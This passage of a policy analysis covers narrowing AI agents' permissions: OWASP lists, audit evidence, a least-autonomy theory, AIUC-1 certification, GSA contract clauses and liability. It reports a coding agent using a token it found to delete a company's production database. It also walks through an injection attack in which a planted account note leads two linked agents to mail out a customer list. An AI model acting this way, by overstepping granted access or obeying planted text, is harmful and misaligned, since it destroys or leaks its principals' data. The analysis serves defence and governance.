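The 2026 list covers models that work as a component inside an application. OWASP refers developers to a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, once a model chooses tools, carries memory between sessions and triggers events in other systems. OWASP (2025) published that list in December 2025 after more than a year of work by over 100 contributors. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests ignoring the product's label and asking whether each system can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. Mend.io sells software that inventories these capabilities, but the questions are sensible because a product marketed as a chatbot may well be able to change customer records.

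The rule of least agency comes from the agentic list. Least privilege limits which actions an agent can take, while least agency also limits when it can take them without human involvement and how long it can keep going. For example, least privilege would let a shop's agent issue refunds but keep it out of the payroll. Least agency might let it issue small refunds on its own, require review for larger ones, and stop it after a certain number in an hour.

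Some of the necessary limits already exist as ways to control runaway costs. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security recommends a budget for each user and session, a maximum number of steps and tool calls, time limits, and circuit breakers that halt abnormal activity. These also restrict autonomy, and a deployer can set them as numbers. But they are crude, because an agent can do serious harm in its first step, and a long research job may need thousands of harmless steps.

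Larry Maccherone, founder and chief technology officer of the software firm Lumenize, agrees in principle with containing the damage a fooled model can do, but he worries that security teams will respond by adding more gates and approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new each time the agent runs. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency — pointed at the right thing," and argues that systems become safer when agents have enough freedom to find and repair their own faults. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and adapting so that they do not recur.

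He is right that reviewers cannot inspect every action beforehand, but a permission doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do. A read-only login prevents every deletion, including the ones nobody thought of. Fast feedback comes too late for irreversible actions. His argument is stronger where mistakes are reversible, since an agent that breaks and then repairs a test copy of a program may do more good than one that has to stop and ask.

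### The six agencies' advice in practice

On 1 May 2026 six government cyber agencies published joint guidance on AI agents. It tells organisations never to grant an agent broad access and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. This goes further than OWASP, which accepts that some agents need high-impact powers and asks for controls on them.

Common practice is far from this advice. As Anthropic's figures showed, many Claude Code users approve shell commands in advance or bypass permission checks. Those figures cover one company's coding product, not agents in general. But an agent that can run any command on a developer's computer has broad access, and many developers choose to work that way because it saves time.

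Restricting agents to low-risk tasks is also harder than it sounds, because a task's risk depends heavily on what the agent can reach. From its description, most firms would have called the PocketOS agent's task low-risk, and it became dangerous only because of the token the agent found.

A job that sounds risky can also be low-risk if the agent's access is narrow. A mistake by Adobe's pricing agent could reach customers in many countries, but if the agent can't publish its changes without the engineers who review them, the worst it can do is waste their time or make an error they miss. It is more useful to judge an agent by the worst outcome it could cause with everything it can access. By that test, the agencies' two pieces of advice are largely the same, because narrowing an agent's access is what makes many tasks low-risk.

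Some valuable work would still fail the test, such as tracing a fault through several live systems and repairing it. An organisation that followed the guidance strictly would not use agents for this work, while a competitor that ignored it might fix its faults sooner. This gives firms a reason to describe such tasks as low-risk and use agents anyway. Firms are most likely to accept the advice to grant temporary access to one system at a time, because it fits the warning against broad access and would lose less of the benefit.

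### Who should do the narrowing

Advice to narrow permissions is easy to ignore when it is addressed to everyone. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a 2025 international meeting of AI safety researchers in Singapore, divides responsibility for least privilege among developers, deployers and cloud platforms.

The PocketOS case shows why dividing duties this way is useful, and why the duties have to overlap. Cursor as developer, PocketOS as deployer and Railway as cloud platform each controlled different settings, and each could have prevented the loss or made it easier to reverse. Afterwards, each could also point to something the other two had failed to do.

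A platform's choices affect the most agents, because every agent that connects to it is subject to the same limits, including agents from careless builders. But a platform can't tell which of a customer's projects an agent is supposed to be working on. The deployer knows that, and the developer knows which of the agent's tools can run unattended. A rule addressed to only one of the three would miss either the knowledge or the control needed to keep permissions narrow.

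In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on standards for agents in February 2026. NIST already has contact with OWASP's project and hosts OWASP slides on agent security on its website. Private firms can generally choose whether to follow NIST's standards, but federal agencies must follow some of them. The standards are influential largely because buyers, auditors and regulators often cite them instead of writing their own technical requirements. A precise NIST standard on agent permissions could therefore spread well beyond the organizations NIST can bind.

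### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

OWASP can't fine a firm for ignoring its lists. It reports that developers downloaded the 2026 edition more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours, which shows interest but not whether they follow it. The six agencies' guidance is also advice, though a government can order its own departments to follow it.

Contracts are the most direct way to make guidance binding. A buyer can require an agent to meet a named list or a particular control, and a seller that agrees is bound by the contract. OWASP's older guidance on web applications gained force this way. The payment card industry's security standard cited it as an example of good practice. Card companies impose that standard on merchants by contract, so a merchant that had never dealt with OWASP could still have to take account of its advice.

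Audits connect the guidance to standards that firms already follow. An appendix to the 2026 list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including two from NIST, and gives the version of each. OWASP has also published a two-way mapping between its agentic list and AIUC-1, a private standard for certifying AI agents. An auditor checking a firm against one document can use such a mapping to see which parts of the other are also covered. The mapping adds no duties, and a firm that has not agreed to an audit can ignore it. In September, OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, which deals with enforcing limits while an agent runs.

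Regulators can write the guidance into a rule or use it to interpret a general one. European data protection law, for example, requires security "appropriate to the risk" without listing controls for agents. A regulator investigating a leak could ask why an agent used only to summarise mail could also send it, and could cite OWASP's advice to show that the danger and the remedy were well known. The law covers only personal data, so it often wouldn't apply if an agent deleted a firm's own designs or source code.

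Courts can similarly use guidance as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, but only after harm has occurred and someone has sued.

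## Can an outsider check that an agent's permissions are narrow?

Buyers who require narrow permissions must be able to recognise them, as must insurers who charge less for them and courts deciding whether a firm was careful enough. If none of them can tell a narrow agent from a broad one, any seller can claim to follow least privilege, and the broad product will often look better in a demonstration because it stops less often. A careful builder then spends money on narrowing permissions and gets nothing in return.

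An outsider can already inspect an agent's tool list and credentials fairly easily. It is much harder to find out whether the agent needed the tool it used, or what several agents can do together. The best-known certificate for agents mostly tests how an agent behaves within a scope its vendor has chosen.

### Five levels of narrowness

Suppose a shop has a support agent that answers questions about orders and can issue small refunds. The shop can narrow the agent's permissions at five levels: the tools it sees, the steps at which it may use them, the arguments it passes to them, the data it gets back and the authority it delegates. An outsider needs different evidence to check each level.

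To check which tools are available to the agent, an auditor needs the list from the running system. Amazon Web Services warns against keeping the register of approved tools as a static document, because agents then keep finding and calling tools that nobody has reviewed. The auditor also needs to know what each credential allows, and can check this in the payment and mail services' own records instead of relying on the builder's account. On a test copy, the auditor can use the agent's login to try a forbidden action and see whether the service refuses.

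An agent may legitimately have access to a tool but have no reason to use it at a given step. For example, a shop's agent that can issue refunds has no reason to issue one when a customer asks for a delivery date. To check whether tool calls were necessary, an auditor needs a record that links each call to the customer's request and to the rule that allowed it. Someone then has to judge a sample of the calls. Tests like those of Yang and colleagues, which count how often an agent picks a stronger tool than it needs, could replace some of that judgement.

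The arguments of a call are the values the agent fills in, such as the order number and the refund amount. The Secure Controls Framework's *Tool & API Invocation Controls* includes "schema validation", which means checking that these values have the right form. A refund of 5,000 can pass that check even if it is over the firm's limit. An auditor therefore also needs the rules on the values themselves and the results of tests that try a refund just over the limit, a refund on someone else's order, and a hundred small refunds in a row. Firms are least likely to have a rule against repeated small refunds. According to a review of 89 sources by Surapani and colleagues, the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents are limiting accumulated actions and enforcing any limit while the agent runs.

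A tool can also return more data than the agent needs. If an order lookup returns the customer's address, phone number and past purchases, all of it enters the model's input, and a planted instruction could cause the agent to reveal it. An auditor can see this only from samples of what the tools returned, and those samples contain personal data. Privacy also limits what firms keep about the calls themselves. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* allows for logs that hold only hashes or summaries of the arguments. An auditor can use a hash to confirm a value they already have, but can't read an unknown value from it. Running the check on invented customers avoids most of these privacy problems.

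Finally, the agent may hand part of its work to a helper agent. If the main agent shares its own login, the helper can do everything the main agent can. Surapani and colleagues describe sound delegation as a chain in which authority only shrinks as it passes from the user to the organisation running the agent, then to the main agent, its helpers and the tools. An auditor needs to see which credential each helper received and which earlier credential it was derived from.

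The same review describes a tool call by seven elements: the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the session, and evidence of where the instruction came from. A log of all seven would be enough to answer most questions about steps, arguments and delegation, though it would omit the data the tool returned. But Surapani and colleagues found few deployments that can reliably trace an action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

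### How separate permissions combine

An auditor who checks agents one at a time can miss what they can do together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to measure this. The theory starts by arranging a company's systems as a tree, with the whole company at the root, divisions and departments as branches, and single resources such as a database or a mail service as leaves. The distance between two actions on different resources is

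d = F × 1/2^(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources (the root has depth 0). F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the more sensitive resource. Two actions on the same resource have distance 0. Each extra level that two resources share divides the distance by four, so two tables in one department are close together, while a table and a mail service in different divisions are far apart.

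Parisel proves that this distance is an ultrametric, meaning that if you go from one resource to another by way of a third, the longer of the two steps is at least as long as the direct distance. A series of short steps within departments therefore never adds up to a jump between divisions, so someone looking for where authority crosses a boundary can look for one long step.

The theory then turns to the agents. Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other reads, or if they can message each other directly. A meeting counts as influence if the distance between the relevant actions reaches a threshold, θ, which the company's security staff choose. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself plus everything that agents along its chain of influence can do. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

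- **Span:** no two actions in any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a second limit, τ.
- **Authorisation:** the company has explicitly allowed every link that counts as influence.
- **Collusion:** no agent that approves access can influence the agent that uses it, or the other way round, and no chain of influence joins areas that the company meant to keep apart.

The main result about collusion is that lowering θ or examining more agents never removes a finding. If an auditor sees only some of a company's agents and finds a problem among them, it remains a problem however many others there are, because more agents can only add links. A clean result may not hold for all the company's agents, since one outside the sample may connect two inside it. A company could also pass by raising θ, which removes links. Parisel asks companies to keep the chosen value and the reasons for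 it as evidence, and an outsider should ask for both.

### A records agent and a mail agent

A company has one agent that can read customer accounts but can't send anything out, and another that can send mail to any address but has nothing confidential to send. A reviewer who looked at each separately would probably approve both. Then a developer lets them exchange messages so that the mail agent can get a customer's subscription end date before writing a reminder.

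In this example, the accounts and the mail service are in different main divisions, so D is 0. The accounts have a multiplier of 1.75, which Parisel gives to confidential legal and audit files. The distance between reading accounts and sending mail is then 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. θ is 0.21875 and τ is 0.5, as in Parisel's worked example.

Before the change, each agent has a single action, so its span is 0. Afterwards, the link is well above the threshold and works in both directions, so each agent's effective autonomy includes reading accounts and sending mail. Each agent now has a span of 0.875 and fails, although nobody has changed either agent's permissions.

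An attacker could use the link by signing up as a customer and writing in the notes field of his account that the full customer list should go to his address. When the records agent looks up his subscription, it reads the note and includes it in its reply. The mail agent mistakes the note for an instruction, asks the records agent for the list and sends it to him. Each agent has used only permissions it was supposed to have. Because a reply can carry an instruction in this way, Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, even one that seems only to hand out tasks.

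The model wrongly passes some systems and wrongly fails others. Suppose the developer limits the channel so that it can carry only a customer number one way and a date the other. This would stop the attack, but the system would still fail the check, because the model records only whether a channel exists.

Suppose instead that the agents share a folder. The records agent writes its summaries there, and the mail agent reads nothing else. The attacker's note could get the whole customer list into the folder, along with an instruction to send it. For shared resources, the model uses the distance between what one agent writes and what the other reads. Here both are the folder, so the distance is 0 and the link doesn't count unless θ is also 0. Parisel leaves exchanges through a shared resource to ordinary access controls, which is defensible, but a company that relied on the calculation would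 miss one of the most obvious ways for data to leak.

The distance also doesn't depend on what an action does. The distance between reading a database and deleting it is 0, and the sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so the measure would not have rated PocketOS's deletion as worse than a harmless read. Nobody has yet tested the theory on a real company, and Parisel leaves that to future work. For now, the theory may be most useful as a list of what an auditor should request: every agent, every resource two agents share, every message channel between agents, and the areas the company means to keep apart.

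### The Agent Control Standard

Most of this evidence would have to come from the software that runs the agent, and each product currently records it in its own way, if at all. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), launched on 27 May 2026 and donated to OWASP by September, is an attempt at a common format. It has three parts and aims to make agents inspectable, traceable and controllable while they run (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*).

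The enforcement points are called hooks. When the agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory, runs code or starts a helper, the program around it pauses and sends the details to a separate policy program. That program can allow, deny or change the action. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds that it can ask about the action or defer it. An auditor could send forbidden actions to a hook and see what happens, without having to understand the rest of the product.

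The event traces record each decision in formats that security teams' monitoring tools already read. The inventory, which ACS calls an agent bill of materials, lists the agent's models, tools, tool servers, memory stores and data sources, and updates when they change. Together, the traces and inventory could supply much of the evidence about tools, steps and arguments.

ACS is still at an early stage. The May release was version 0.1.0, and OWASP's September announcement mentions neither a newer version nor any agent platform that has adopted the standard. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, says it is adopting ACS across its products, but it sells agent security and helped found the standard. Staff at Zenity, another security vendor, coordinate the work. The changes that would let MCP support denying and modifying actions are not planned until version 3, according to a roadmap in one user's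 copy of the Agent Control Standard code repository. Microsoft has also published an Agent Control Specification, a different document with the same initials, so a buyer who asks for "ACS" should say which one.

Fogel explains that products can adopt ACS in layers. The compulsory core is small, and tracing and the live inventory are among the optional layers. A seller could therefore claim to support ACS without offering an auditor either one, so a useful contract would name the layers the seller must support.

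The builder or deployer also runs the program that produces the records. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a working draft from the body that develops internet standards, proposes signed records of agents' conversations and tool calls. A signature lets an auditor detect later changes to a record, but not calls that the program never recorded. To check for missing calls, the auditor can compare the agent's log with the log of the service that received the calls and look for requests that appear in only one.

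### What AIUC-1 tests

Few buyers could do all this themselves, but a certificate lets them rely on somebody else's work. In 2025 a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents. Zeltser, a security executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme has more than 50 controls in six areas.

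Several AIUC-1 controls concern permissions. One, as reproduced by LatticeFlow AI, restricts an agent's access and actions to "those consistent with operational context and declared objectives". Another, summarised in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, requires safeguards against tool calls that take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond the intended scope. According to myctrl.tools, outside experts must test tool calls at least every three months and report what they tested, what they found and what the vendor fixed. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that the testing includes over 5,000 attack scenarios.

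This is more than a review of paperwork and should catch an agent that is easy to trick into misusing its tools, but it is weaker evidence that the agent's permissions are narrow. The vendor declares the objectives, and Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. A vendor that describes its product as a general office assistant can justify access to mail, files and payments, and passing the tests then shows that the agent stayed within that broad scope. A test of behaviour also doesn't reveal permissions that the agent held but didn't use, unless someone examines its credentials too.

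A certified company's agent can also be deployed with a bad configuration. Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's data, reports that the audit firm Schellman has audited it against AIUC-1, and that the requirements for coding agents cover their identity and permissions. But an audit of Cursor's product would not normally have covered the token that PocketOS had created at Railway.

Vendors choose their AIUC-1 auditor from a list that, according to Sensiba, includes Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind and, provisionally, Sensiba itself. Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison implies that vendors pay for AIUC-1 audits. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason not to look too closely. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers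 Hire Their Own Referees* objects on the same grounds to letting AI developers choose their own safety auditors.

AIUC's position is more unusual because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certified firms. According to Schellman, AIUC's staff first help the vendor close gaps and then test the result. Schellman collects the audit evidence and says it acts only as an assessor. AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. This argument is reasonable to the extent that AIUC bears those losses itself. An outside body may also become involved. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported in October that AIUC had teamed up with the AICPA, the American accountants' association that governs SOC 2, a widely used report on service companies'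 security controls.

### Permissions that change after the audit

Even a strict, independent audit only describes the agent as it was on the day of the audit. Afterwards, a developer can connect a new tool, an administrator can replace a read-only token with a broader one, and a user can choose "always allow". The records agent and the mail agent became dangerous when somebody opened a channel between them, which would not have changed the list of either agent's permissions.

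More frequent testing helps a little. Fin, a certified vendor, says that an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with tests at least every three months. If someone widens a permission at a random moment, about six weeks will pass on average before the next test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* says that certificates for ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, last three years with yearly checks, so the average wait would be six months. Both waits are far too long to prevent a loss like PocketOS's. Zeltser adds that the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test.

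A certificate could instead list the changes that end its validity. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommends something similar for high-risk uses of AI. The assessment would name the system, its operating limits and the changes that require a new assessment. A live inventory like the one ACS describes could then trigger an alert when the agent's tools no longer matched the certified list. The inventory would also have to cover credentials and channels between agents to detect problems like the stray token at PocketOS and the link between the two agents.

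Auditors could also certify a ceiling on an agent's permissions instead of the permissions it has at the time of the audit. If the mail service blocks a particular agent's account from sending, whatever its developer or users choose, then changes below that ceiling matter much less. The auditor has to establish who can raise the ceiling and whether the service records each increase. This suits simple agents best, because a ceiling high enough for an agent that repairs live systems would allow a lot of damage.

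How much drift matters also depends on who is checking the permissions. A buyer wants to know what the agent will be able to do after the sale, and an insurer wants to know what it will be able to do throughout the policy, so both need the limits to stay in place or a warning when they change. A court is examining a single past event, so it often doesn't need the certificate if the service that carried out the action kept a record of which credential the agent used and what that credential allowed at the time.

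## Do buyers' rules push agents toward narrow permissions?

A large buyer can refuse to buy an agent unless it has a particular control, which gives the builder a reason to add that control before anything goes wrong. The US government now sets such conditions when it buys AI. These conditions protect its data and give it some record of what an agent did, but they do not specify which tools and permissions the agent may have.

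### One version or two

A condition of sale covers only the product the buyer receives. It extends to other customers if the builder finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same version.

Suppose a government contract would earn a builder $4 million a year but requires its agent to ask for approval before deleting anything. Maintaining the approval step costs $0.5 million a year. A separate government version costs another $1 million a year, because the builder has to test and update two products. If every customer gets the approval step, some find it annoying and leave, which costs the builder $0.6 million a year. The contract then nets the builder $2.9 million with one version and $2.5 million with two, so it adds the step for everyone. If losing those customers cost $1.5 million instead, it would keep two versions.

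But an approval step rarely needs a separate version. The builder can make it a setting that is on for the government and off for everyone else. If the setting costs $50,000 a year to support, the builder earns $3.45 million, more than with either of the other choices. Other customers can now turn the step on, but it stays off by default. Many limits on tools and autonomy are settings like this, so a big buyer is more likely to make narrow permissions available than to make them the default.

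The effect is stronger for controls that require rebuilding. If a hosting platform's tokens allow both reading and deleting, separating the two means changing how the platform checks every request. Once the platform has done this for one buyer, it has little reason to withhold narrower tokens from other customers. Those customers would still have to choose them, though, and at PocketOS the easiest choice was the broadest token. To change the default for others, a buyer would have to require the builder to ship its ordinary commercial product with the limit switched on.

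Sellers can also try to get a condition dropped. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the US government, responded to a draft contract clause that would have made contractors keep improving how they detect and correct bias and other faults in a model's output. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors don't control the models they use, so the duty would require "a Government-specific variant of each commercial model", and gave the cost of that variant as a reason to weaken the rule. The final clause replaced the whole set of principles behind that duty with a single obligation to make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The drafts drew plenty of other criticism, so the Coalition's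 argument may not have decided the matter, but a seller could make the same argument against a costly rule on permissions.

### What the federal rules require

Two memoranda from the White House budget office set the general policy. One of them, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies how to buy AI. *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the memo's subjects as competition, cost, dependence on one vendor, privacy, intellectual property and data management. The summary does not mention what an agent may access.

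The other memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. As the National Law Review summarises it, agencies must provide human oversight and safeguards for human intervention, and must stop or pause any "high-impact" AI that falls short of the minimum requirements. They can waive some of those requirements if they report the waiver publicly. These rules affect an agent's autonomy but, going by this summary, do not specify which actions need a person's approval. They also seem to be written for decisions about individuals, since they require remedies or appeals for the people affected. An agent that tidies up an agency's files could do serious damage without making such a decision.

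The most detailed rules come from the General Services Administration (GSA), whose contracts other federal agencies use to buy goods and services. It published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026 and a revised draft in June. The final clause took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause covers purchases of an "agentic system" as well as chatbots and writing tools, and that it overrides conflicting terms from the seller. Formal rulemaking is still to come, so the wording may change.

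According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, GSA's final AI contract clause requires "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability" for the use the government has contracted for. The builder must supply these means, and the agency has to use them. An agent that ships with its approval step switched off could therefore comply, provided the agency can switch it on. The means also need only be "commercially reasonable", which depends on what sellers can be expected to offer, so the clause is unlikely to push a builder far beyond the rest of the market.

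**Logging.** The March draft required a system that uses "agentic processes" to summarise its steps from input to output, including its decision points, its reasons for passing work to a particular model and the sources it retrieved. According to MeriTalk, the final clause requires a summary of the steps the system records. The agency can read the summary in the user interface, if there is one, or get it through a documented programming interface with an audit trail for administrators. This is probably more than many private customers get, but if the builder's software records little, a summary with little detail might comply.

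The clause also requires audit logs of how contractors handle government data (ExecutiveGov, *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs*, 2026). The June draft required these logs to track processing without capturing the data itself (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). This protects privacy but makes some misuse of permissions hard to find, because a log might show that an agent sent a message but not what the message contained.

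**Access.** The March draft doesn't limit an agent's tools or what its credentials allow. It has a rule much like least privilege for the contractor's staff, but not for the agent. The contractor must log and justify its staff's access to government data and keep that access to "the minimum necessary for system functionality". The June draft mentions "tool calls" and "agent actions" in a definition that settles who owns the material an agent draws on. None of the duties in the final clause that MeriTalk and the law firms describe limits an agent's tools or permissions either.

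Other parts of the clause create some indirect pressure to narrow permissions. Contractors generally have to keep government data on agreed premises or in cloud services authorised by FedRAMP, the federal cloud security programme. If a federal agency used the mailbox assistant from OWASP's example, an attack that forwarded the inbox to an outsider would move government data outside those locations. A contractor could guard against that by removing the assistant's ability to send email or restricting the recipients. The rule doesn't address a deletion like PocketOS's, because the data isn't moved anywhere. The contractor would have to report the loss within 72 hours, since the reporting duty covers incidents that affect whether data is available, but reporting would not prevent the deletion.

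An agency that wants narrow permissions can ask for them in an individual order. For an agent that summarises mail, the order could require a read-only login, no sending function, and notice before either changes. The March draft expressly let the two sides supplement its data-handling terms for each order. Wiley reports that, where compliance depends on how an agency configures the system, the final clause requires the contractor to provide the guidance, documentation and technical capability needed to comply. But somebody at the agency has to know what to ask for, and the standard text doesn't prompt them.

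The June draft also required contractors, after the sale, to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes and to report within seven days of noticing that a change had weakened a model's guardrails. This is similar to the warning a buyer needs when an agent's permissions widen, but it covers only what the seller does. If the agency's own administrator replaced a read-only token with a broader one, nobody would have to report it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that contractors often learn of changes to someone else's model only when its developer publishes release notes, and asked that contractors be required to report only what they know or could reasonably discover.

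### When a buyer wants fewer limits

Buyers want agents that can do more, and some use their bargaining power to remove limits. The budget office's purchasing memorandum tells agencies to write requirements that "make it easy for vendors to offer state-of-the-art AI capabilities". The March draft of the GSA clause went further by giving the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and to connect it to government systems as that purpose required. The draft also barred the system from refusing a request because of the seller's discretionary policies.

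The draft followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Anthropic and the defence department had disagreed over the company's restrictions on military use of its models. That dispute was about limits on use, meaning the purposes a customer may pursue with a model, rather than limits on access, meaning what an agent can reach and change while pursuing them.

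A buyer can reject a builder's usage restrictions and still want narrow permissions. A military planning office might insist on a model that answers any lawful question, but give it a login that can read supply records and not alter them, because a leak or a deleted database would hurt the office as much as it would any company. Conversely, an agent can follow a strict usage policy and still hold an administrator's token that lets it delete everything by mistake. The dispute does show that a powerful customer may regard a builder's restrictions as an obstacle, which matters because builders impose some access limits themselves. It doesn't show that the defence department wants agents with broad access.

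The March draft could have blurred the two kinds of limit. It barred refusals to produce "data outputs", and it defined Data Outputs to include "any other output or action produced by the AI System". Suppose a coding agent has a safety check that stops it from deleting production databases, and an official asks it to delete one. If the definition applies, the block looks like a refusal based on the seller's discretionary policy. A lawyer could reply that the definition doesn't apply, because the ban uses the phrase in lower case and is about answers and analyses. Even so, a cautious seller might remove the check, or let the agency turn it off, to avoid the argument. A read-only login chosen by the agency would not raise this problem, because the customer would have set the limit.

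GSA retreated from part of this in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and only the features needed to fulfil it. This makes it easier to narrow permissions, because both sides can compare the agent's access with the contracted task, such as summarising mail. A licence for any lawful purpose would justify almost any permission. But the June draft still banned policy-based refusals, as Letson and colleagues point out, and its definition of outputs still included actions.

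The March draft's penalties also suggest what GSA prioritized. The government could suspend the use of a system over any performance problem, but it could charge the contractor for removing the system only if it had ended the contract over the "Unbiased AI Principles", which required truthful and politically neutral answers. Giving an agent far too much access would not have breached those principles.

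### What private buyers can obtain

Private contracts are mostly confidential, so it is harder to see what companies demand. The dispute over the GSA clause gives indirect evidence, because firms that sell AI services to the government usually buy the underlying model from another company. GSA wanted these firms to pass its requirements on to their suppliers or get written confirmation that the suppliers met them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that the major model providers sell on non-negotiable standard terms and don't issue such confirmations for individual customers.

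The Coalition had a reason to exaggerate, since it was arguing for lighter duties. But its members include large companies, and if they can't change a provider's terms, a small firm buying a few subscriptions can't either. The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate with the leading providers and publish a list of the providers it accepts for contractors to choose from. That would put the government's full buying power behind one set of terms. Private buyers could also copy the list, though it would be useful for permissions only if GSA had negotiated over them.

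The Coalition also wanted contractors to be able to rely on documents that providers already publish, such as SOC 2 reports, certificates for the security standard ISO 27001, and FedRAMP approvals. Private buyers rely on the same kinds of documents, which mainly describe how a provider protects its own systems. A buyer can learn from them whether the provider's engineers can read the buyer's data, but not whether its new agent will be able to delete that data.

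Security questionnaires, which many companies send to a seller before buying, can have the same gap. A seller asked whether it follows least privilege can truthfully answer yes based on how it manages its own staff's accounts. A buyer learns more by asking which of the agent's functions are on at installation, whether each can work with a read-only login, and whether an administrator can switch one off so that users can't turn it back on. If an administrator can't, a limit agreed before the purchase holds only as long as no user changes the settings.

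Buyers can set some controls without the provider's consent. A company that connects an agent to its own database chooses the login, and no term in the provider's contract stops it from choosing one with narrow permissions. It needs the provider's cooperation for features only the provider can build, such as finer permissions, an approval step inside a tool, or a usable log. Bargaining power therefore matters less for simple agents working on a company's own systems than for agents that work through another firm's platform, as PocketOS's did.

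Administrator controls are probably the most useful thing a private buyer can pay for, because they let it set permissions for its whole staff. Anthropic's switch to auto mode, for example, left administrators' own choices in place. But administrators can loosen limits as easily as tighten them, and a company whose agent keeps stopping for approval may look for one that interrupts less.

### Agents that no purchasing office sees

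Even a well-written condition applies only to agents bought under it, and GSA narrowed its clause between the June draft and the final version. The draft applied whenever a language model would process government data, with exceptions for incidental uses and common products such as word processors. According to Mondaq, the final version applies only if the government is buying a system in which the language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause doesn't apply if the contractor uses the model only in internal systems that the government doesn't access, even if some government data passes through them.

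Suppose a contractor is building a website for a federal agency, and one of its developers uses a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent finds a token in a file and uses it to delete the project's database. GSA's AI clause probably wouldn't apply, because the agency bought a website and never had access to the coding agent. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that the contract's other rules on protecting government information would still bind the contractor. Those rules might make the contractor responsible for the loss, but GSA's conditions for AI would not have affected the coding agent.

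The Coalition had asked for this kind of exclusion, and its objection to the June draft had some merit. It read the draft as requiring contractors' employees to log each use of an ordinary AI tool, including for drafting, research and help with code, which it called unworkable. But the exclusion exempts coding agents, which often have the broadest access and which individual developers often choose themselves.

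Outside government, employees start using many agents without going through a purchasing office. A developer can subscribe to an individual Claude Code plan with a credit card. Anyone can connect an agent to tools from a public MCP repository without paying, so there is no sale on which a buyer could impose conditions. The employee accepts the standard terms, logs the agent in with a work account, and gives it all of that account's permissions. The company's security team may find out only after something goes wrong.

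A company can still influence these agents through the services it formally buys, such as its mail service, code host and cloud platform. If it chooses a code host that lets administrators ban classic tokens and set an expiry date on the rest, those limits also apply to an agent that a developer installed privately. So does a cloud platform's requirement that a second person approve the deletion of a production database. Governments can use their purchases in the same way, and the buyer doesn't need to know which agents its staff are using. This works less well when an agent uses an employee's own login in a browser, because the platform then can't tell the agent from the employee. To treat them differently, the platform has to give agents their own identities, and the buyer has to stop staff from letting agents use employee logins.

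## Who is liable when an agent with too much permission does harm?

A firm that expects to pay for the damage its agent does has a reason to limit the agent's access. The strength of that reason depends on who suffers the damage. A company that loses its own data may recover very little from the agent's builder, because their contract caps the builder's liability. The company's customers can claim from the company, but seldom from the builder. A stranger can try to sue anyone involved, though courts award nothing for some of the harm agents do.

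### Three claimants

When a deployer loses data, its contract with the builder largely determines what it can recover. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year and exclude lost profits. Under such terms, a firm that pays $200 a month for a coding agent could recover at most $2,400, even if the agent destroyed data worth $500,000. Some firms leave the customer with the whole loss, as JPMorgan does when its clients' AI agents cause losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The builder can also argue that the deployer caused part of the damage, for instance by leaving a powerful token in a file the agent could read, as PocketOS did.

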